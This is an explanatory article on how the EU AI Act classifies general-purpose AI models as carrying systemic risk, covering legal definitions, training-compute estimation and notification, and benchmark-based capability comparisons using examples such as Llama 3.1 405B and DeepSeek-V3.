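# High-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act: deciding when a model carries systemic risk and documenting what it can do

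## What the AI Act means by high-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that a bank or a school uses, and its strictest rules for these depend on what people use them for. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which other companies build into their own products. A regulator assessing such a model does not yet know how it will be used. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, an article of June 2026, compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

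Every provider of a general-purpose model must provide some documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must provide much more, and a model's classification depends mainly on whether it has "high-impact capabilities".

### The three definitions

Article 3(63), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Excelling at one task is not enough to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained specifically for chess using 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a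 count of computing steps), which is not a general-purpose model if chess is all it can do competently.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This definition is relative to other models and does not specify a skill or score, or mention harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. In a separate set of questions and answers, it describes this class of models as the most advanced "at that point in time", together with models of equivalent impact, and adds that which models belong to it may change as society adapts to stronger models.

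A relative standard means the legislature doesn't have to rewrite a list of skills every year, but it has drawbacks. The definition leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", and whether a new model must match them in all respects or only some. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a "moving target problem" in which an older model can drop out of the class when better models arrive, even though its risks and uses have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. In practice, the Act's fixed presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP reduces the first problem, since a model stays above that threshold when a competitor overtakes it.

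Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

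Which risks count as systemic depends heavily on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways. On the first reading, a whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Hardly anything then qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the second, the most advanced models need only have the relevant capability, even if weaker models share it. Ordinary text generation then qualifies, and almost any harm from text could be systemic. The third reading is a matter of degree. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk is specific to the most advanced models when that combination is significantly higher for them than for lesser ones. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the third reading prevails. The Act's structure supports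 their conclusion, because measuring capability by benchmarks and training compute makes little sense if every model has the relevant capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues also ask what "the Union market" covers. On a narrow reading, it means commercial interests, so discrimination or damage to public debate would count only through their economic effects. They favour a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of how the Union constitutes its market. The definition gives some support to this reading because it lists effects on fundamental rights among the sources of market impact, though they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

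### Two routes into the class, and what follows

Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Under point (b), the Commission decides, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a). It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

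The words "or an impact" make point (b) broader than point (a). They allow the Commission to classify a model as carrying systemic risk if it is not among the most advanced models but has as much impact as they do.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two layers of duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers), inform the companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the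 model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the Article 53 duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's provisions but not Article 51. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels new and amended passages, and Article 51 has no such labels, so the two routes and the figure of 10^25 FLOP have not changed since 2024. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must change the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

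### Legal weight and dates

The Act binds providers directly, but the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 do not. The Commission says this in the guidelines and adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect the Commission, which imposes the fines, to dispute its approach. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's overview, lists no later guidelines on general-purpose models as of August 2026.

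The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary. Providers that sign it can point to its measures to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission expects them to explain their measures, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. The Commission can also count adherence to the Code in a signatory's favour when setting a fine.

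Sources disagree on how much protection the Code gives. Hacker and colleagues write that providers who sign and follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which European bodies draw up at the Commission's request, and describe the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist. On that view, the Code gives signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but they must still demonstrate it.

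The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could decide how to classify models from that day, but it had no enforcement powers over these models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

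### Advanced, dangerous, relied upon

The Act considers a model's capabilities for two purposes. Point (a) of Article 51(1) concerns whether they place the model among the most advanced, while the assessment under Article 55 concerns whether they can cause harm on a large scale. The capabilities relevant to each overlap only partly. Skill at competition mathematics separates strong models from weak ones but harms nobody. Models well behind the frontier can still cause harm, and Hacker and colleagues cite image models that people have used to make sexualised fake pictures of real women and men.

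A capability that is neither rare nor dangerous in itself can still do damage if people act on the model's output without checking it.

Two tasks help to keep these apart. The Act lists neither of them, and they serve purely as illustrations.

The first is writing secure code for critical systems, such as the software that runs a power grid or a hospital network. Working well on large, complicated programs is difficult, so success at it is fair evidence that a model is advanced. The danger comes mostly from a related skill, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities. Mondaq makes this point about Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and reports claims that users without formal security training built working exploits with it. Relying on a model's code is also a risk, since an unnoticed flaw in a control system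 may stay there for years.

The second is summarising legal histories, such as the earlier rulings in a long case or the successive amendments to a statute. Many mid-ranking models can write a fluent summary, so fluency is poor evidence of advanced capability, though accuracy over a very long record may be better evidence. It is hard to see how someone would use this skill as a weapon, but a lawyer who trusts a summary containing an invented ruling can lose a client's case. Hacker and colleagues argue that false output of this kind can destabilise institutions at scale, and that the Act's definition misses it. They seem to be right about the definition if "specific" is read as a matter of degree. On that reading, invented rulings would count only if the most advanced models made the risk significantly worse than older models do, and better models may well invent fewer rulings.

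### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, or whether the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) restates Article 51(1) as requiring either high-impact capabilities or designation by the Commission. The Paul, Weiss memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the Article 3(65) definition among the conditions.

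Hacker and colleagues make the fullest argument for the stricter test. They argue from the Act's purpose and structure that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, though they accept that the phrase "any of the following" seems at first glance to make them sufficient. The Act defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities and adds requirements of significance and spread, which they think a model must also meet. They object that the literal reading would put one of the most advanced models in the class even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from exhibiting systemic risk.

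One way to test this is to apply the usual methods for interpreting EU law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which addresses a different question, lists the ordinary meaning of the text, its place among related provisions, and its purpose, along with general principles such as proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

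The ordinary meaning of Article 51(1) favours the reading that meeting either condition is enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under that article, a model "shall be classified" this way if it meets any of the conditions, and neither condition refers to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The best counterargument is that the name of the class contains the term "systemic risk", and a defined term should affect the meaning of a provision wherever it appears.

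Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also fairly strongly supports the reading that high-impact capabilities are enough for systemic risk. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. A model therefore "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", or if it has a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. The legislature has already inferred risk from capability, and the recital doesn't require anyone to prove the risk separately. Still, recitals cannot override the articles, and "should be considered" is how a drafter would phrase a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions.

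Article 52(2), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, provides for an exception. A provider whose model meets the capability condition may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, and so should not be in the class. This is the strongest textual support for Hacker and colleagues, because the exception would have no purpose if high-impact capabilities always meant systemic risk. But under Article 52(3), the provider must demonstrate the absence of risk. If it cannot, the Commission rejects its arguments and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

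The European Commission's guidelines likewise state that high-impact capabilities "determine" classification and that the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets either condition. They also acknowledge that a model with such capabilities may sometimes present no systemic risk. When the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the model is "no longer" in the class, and the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. This timing implies that the model was in the class until then.

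The Commission disagrees with the academic paper about guardrails. It considers mitigations that a provider has made or plans to make unsuitable grounds for exclusion, because the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and mitigating. This view seems to fit the Act's purpose better. If good safeguards took a model out of Article 55, the provider would no longer have any duty under that article to maintain them. Requiring proof of systemic risk before Article 55 applies would also reverse the procedure, since the evaluations under that article are a main way of finding out what the risks are. Proportionality supports the opposite view, because the provider of a harmless frontier model should not bear the full burden of the regime, and Article 52(2) exists for that case.

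High-impact capabilities are therefore enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, but the provider can sometimes have it removed by proving that it poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues are right that systemic risk has a role of its own, but this role is narrower than they claim, because the provider must prove the absence of risk. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Until then, a provider whose model has these capabilities would be unwise to wait for proof of risk before complying, because under the guidelines its arguments do not suspend its duties. It is also unclear what argument would succeed for a model that really is among the most advanced, since the guidelines rule out arguments based on mitigations and give no example of a characteristic that would be sufficient.

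## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission

A provider cannot benchmark a model before training it, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute, which the provider can calculate in advance. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though the provider can try to rebut this. The provider counts the compute itself and has to start before the main training run begins.

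The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative, so some models above it may not count as general-purpose and some below it may. A model therefore usually comes under Chapter V at 10^23 FLOP and enters the systemic-risk class at a hundred times that amount.

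### What counts as cumulative compute

Under Recital 111, training compute includes the computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The recital names pre-training (the long first run on a very large body of data), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning (shorter training that adapts the model afterwards). The European Commission's guidelines give a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. They also list examples, which the Commission may revise as techniques change.

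| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations, including adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
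| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No |

Discarded samples can add substantially to the compute a provider must count. If a provider has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Research experiments are not counted because they improve the model only through what the staff learn from them.

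The guidelines are less clear about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the provider adjusts the model's parameters according to how well each attempt scored. They exclude the compute used to train the reward model that does the scoring, but their list doesn't mention the compute used to generate the attempts. This compute very probably counts, since generating the attempts contributes to the model's capabilities and closely resembles generating private synthetic data. A provider that leaves it out should at least record that choice.

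### Two ways of estimating

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, and L the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

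In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over 23 days. Utilisation is the input most likely to be wrong. If it were actually 35%, the estimate would be too high, and the error would use up nearly the whole error margin when measured against the estimate, or exceed it when measured against the true compute.

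The architecture-based method counts the operations directly. A neural network learns through forward passes, in which it processes data, and backward passes, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter. Multiplying the number of full passes by the operations in each gives the total. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), there is a widely used approximation:

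C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass.

The approximation leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the input. The European Commission considers this safe when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. Every current language model meets that condition by a wide margin, so providers that train on very long documents cannot use it to tell when the omitted part matters.

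### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure with its highest confidence label. The estimate is nearly four times the threshold, and reducing it by 30% would still leave about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

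DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a "mixture-of-experts" model. It consists partly of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is about a third of the threshold when calculated from its active parameters. Using the total of 671 billion would give about 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The European Commission defines P in its short formula as the total number of parameters, which could mislead readers, but it offers that formula only for some dense models. For other models the general method applies, and under that method a parameter that isn't used to process a token adds no operations. The active count is therefore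 the right one, and a provider of such a model should state in its notes which number it used.

The short formula covers only the training passes, so a careful provider adds the other items in the table. For DeepSeek-V3, these would have to total 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the main run, to take the model over the threshold. Generating text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per active parameter per token. A model of the same size could generate a trillion tokens of private training data with about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need to generate about 90 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. For a model with an initial estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same additional items could easily take the total over the threshold.

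### When the two weeks start

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know that a model will meet the condition before it does. Recital 112 explains that they plan large training runs carefully and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

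The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts when the provider makes the estimate. Suppose a provider plans a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which requires 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the run takes about 70 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 24. If the provider makes its estimate on the day the run starts, the notice is due by day 14, before the run passes the threshold and eight weeks before training ends.

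Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) studied the same question for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Their report, *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposes that notification should be due when a developer commits resources to pre-training. It also calls for a clearer account of how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold. The Commission takes a similar approach to timing. On certainty, it refers to cases where a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, which doesn't help much when the planned compute is just under the threshold.

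The error margin makes such cases fairly common. With a margin of 30%, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models above the threshold for which Epoch AI gives a number, six fall within this range. The guidelines tie notification to the estimate, so a provider that honestly arrives at 9 × 10^24 has no clear duty to notify. Contacting the AI Office would still be sensible, because notifying unnecessarily would do the provider little harm, whereas notifying late can lead to a fine.

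A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute during and after training. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including further training after release, as part of one lifecycle. Successive updates can therefore take a model over the threshold months after it reached the market, and the two-week notification period then starts when the provider knows this will happen.

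The notice must give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing. The provider can attach arguments that the model should not be classified as carrying systemic risk. Failing to notify does not postpone the extra duties, and the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

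### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

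Some modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, typically because its provider has not published the model's size or the amount of training data. They instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For a very large closed model, this substitute can be far stricter than a third of the actual training compute, so a modifier has good reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

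If the original model carries systemic risk and the modification passes the test, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The ordinary documentation need only cover the modification and the new training data.

The guidelines do not explicitly cover modifications to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But providers must count the compute used to train any existing weights they start from, so a company that trained DeepSeek-V3 further with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would reach a total of about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and would apparently have to notify the Commission.

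The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated small and large models unequally. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. The test's weakness is that compute measures the size of a change better than its effect. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals could increase the risk more than a long one that teaches it another language. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the short run as significant. However, the Commission's FAQ is more reassuring to modifiers than the guidelines, and describes them as becoming providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. A framework in the JRC's collection would classify modified models by changes in their behaviour, which is closer to what the Act is concerned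 with but requires testing.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Erben and colleagues give several reasons for using training compute. Research on scaling laws, the statistical relationships between the resources put into a model and its performance, has linked more compute to greater capability. Developers can estimate compute before they build anything. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies with large budgets and has little effect on small developers. Erben and colleagues concede that the measure is imperfect but consider the alternatives worse for judging a model before deployment. Heim and Leonie Koessler had similarly argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, but should not rely on it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

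Their remaining reason is that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company, for instance, could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. A regulator with access to records can check more easily than the public can. Epoch AI places 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP but gives only nine of them its high-precision label. For many of the others, the developer published too little, so Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores or from what it knew of the developer's resources.

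Epoch tested estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knew, and they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold of 10^25. An outsider's estimate can therefore give the AI Office a reason to ask questions, but a provider's own records are much better evidence.

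### Where compute misleads

The main objection is that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Erben and colleagues make this point themselves, and say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Better training methods are one cause, because they let developers get more capability from the same compute. Inflection AI reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The older Inflection-2 reportedly used more, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, yet Inflection-2.5 outperformed it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch doubted the 40% figure and listed both models at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but even at that figure the newer model did better with the same compute.

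Distillation leaves a gap in the compute count. A provider trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent, and the student gains some of the parent's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The provider need not count the compute used to train the parent. It must count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but this is usually far smaller. A parent with 400 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the threshold, even if training that parent took several times 10^25 FLOP.

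Computing power spent when people use a model does not count towards the threshold, because it is used after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and their results improve with the extra computation. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of such models from their scores because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. It thinks the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

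These effects all allow capable models to stay below the threshold. Compute also doesn't measure particular skills, and two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in how securely they write code or how accurately they summarise a long series of rulings, depending on their training data. Compute is still a reasonable first filter, provided that the Commission uses the rest of Article 51. A provider can contest a classification that the threshold gets wrong, but a strong model below the threshold may go unnoticed unless someone tests it. DeepSeek-V3 is an obvious candidate for testing, and its benchmark scores matter more to its classification than its compute does.

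### How many models exceed the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. It did not count variants of the same base model separately. The total must be higher now, because developers have released many large models since then. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish its own list of models with systemic risk. That list would be a better guide to classification because it would reflect successful challenges and designations.

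The 2025 count was already above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend covering. They would set the threshold to pick out the most advanced models and move it as the frontier moves. On Epoch's figures, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have come close to this in mid-2025, when 12 models had estimates at or above it and another eight had no numerical estimate. But it would have excluded GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were no longer at the frontier but remained capable. Whether such models should be covered depends on whether the class is meant for the most advanced models, as the definition in Article 3(64) indicates, or for every model above some level of danger.

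The European Commission had not adjusted the threshold by late July 2026. There is a case for raising it, because growing budgets and better hardware bring more ordinary models above it, and a case for lowering it, because more efficient training produces strong models below it. No single threshold can solve both problems. Raising it and relying more on benchmarks and designation for efficient models seems better, though the AI Office would have to do more testing of its own.

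California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were estimated to exceed that level. But Epoch AI projects that the number of such models will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that 10^26 could become difficult to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years.

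## Comparing a model with the most advanced ones on benchmarks

Article 51(1)(a) allows benchmarks as evidence of high-impact capabilities, but the Act doesn't name any or set a score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a detailed method in which a provider or regulator runs a model on several benchmarks, combines the results into one score, and compares it with a reference model's score.

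Their proposal is one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. It is not Commission policy, and according to a notice at the front, the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The authors do not address whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should be widely accepted. Rough signs of this are more than 100 citations or regular use by developers to compare frontier models. It should test general abilities or add a skill that the rest of the basket lacks. It should not be saturated, which they define as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. If providers are to test their own models, all the questions should be public. Running the benchmark should take roughly no more than $1,000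 in access charges and three days of one skilled person's time. If a benchmark exceeds these limits, the regulator can specify a smaller subset.

They admit that such indicators are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they would leave the final decision to whoever selects the benchmarks, perhaps with advice from a multidisciplinary expert group. One possible basket has six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task |
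|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 problems) | Fixing real faults in open-source software |
| MLE-bench Lite | Machine-learning engineering |

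The last two benchmarks test models as agents, which use tools over many steps. The study's worked example uses only the first four, so it includes no agentic tasks.

Requiring public questions lets providers check their own models, but the questions and answers can then end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep hidden test sets to detect this. Providers could not use the hidden sets to assess their models in advance.

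### Turning four scores into one

The single score comes from research on "observational scaling laws". To find an ordinary scaling law, a developer trains a series of models of different sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead analyses the results of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explain about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and the researchers interpreted it as general capability.

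Within a family of models that share a training recipe, this measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

S is the capability measure and C the training compute. θ and ν differ between families, so equal compute need not give equal capability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the technique to 33 models. For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score and divided by a scale factor that reflects how widely the scores vary. This standardisation lets them combine tests with different scales. They then weighted the standardised scores by the first component:

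Score = Σ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here x is the model's result on benchmark i, m the average result, s the scale factor and c the benchmark's weight in the first component. Only x changes from one model to the next, so the formula simplifies to:

Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval. The results go in as fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. A model with average results scores about zero, and one with perfect results scores 4.90. GPQA Diamond has the largest coefficient mainly because the models' results on it are closest together, so each percentage point counts for more. In the component itself, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%.

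The table shows what each benchmark contributes for three of the models:

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% → 1.91 | 76.3% → 1.98 | 73.2% → 1.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% → 1.44 | 55.1% → 1.80 | 35.9% → 1.17 |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% → 1.09 | 66.2% → 1.52 | 45.2% → 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% → 1.79 | 88.4% → 1.75 | 82.9% → 1.64 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
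| Score in the study | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.52 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the published coefficients are rounded. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, which they expect to lose very little accuracy. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, either equally or with weights that the regulator chooses. An equally weighted average puts these three models in the same order, with DeepSeek-V3 at 72%, GPT-4o at 64% and Llama 3.1 405B at 59%.

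### Why DeepSeek and Llama change places

The study uses GPT-4o as its illustrative threshold, and its results differ from those of the compute rule in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 is above the threshold, but the compute rule does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than ten times as much compute, is below the threshold, but the rule presumes that it has them.

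About 85% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama comes from GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. The models are fairly close on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. These results are good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was better at difficult science and mathematics questions, but much weaker evidence that it was more advanced in general.

It also doesn't establish that DeepSeek-V3 has high-impact capabilities, because that depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and based it on the models of February 2025. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, is. Changing the reference model gives these results:

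| Reference model | Threshold | Models at or above it, of 33 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | Below | Below |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.78 | 6 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | Above | Below |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 14 | Above | Above |

With o1-preview as the reference, the two methods give the same result for DeepSeek-V3 and different results only for Llama. PCA can rank models, but it can't determine how far down the ranking models still count as "the most advanced". The study leaves that to the enforcement authority as a legal and policy decision.

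There may be no obvious gap at which to draw the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten strongest models in its data were within about 0.2 units of each other on its capability scale. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated the strongest of the ten from the weakest.

The scores also don't measure danger or reliability. HumanEval checks whether a short program works, which is little evidence that a model can write secure code for a power grid. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can summarise a long series of rulings.

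### Screening in three steps

Testing every model on every benchmark would be unnecessarily expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a tiered procedure, with illustrative percentages:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, assume that it does not have high-impact capabilities.
2. Run GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. Exclude the model if it scores below 40% and 45% respectively.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, calculate the overall score and compare it with the threshold.

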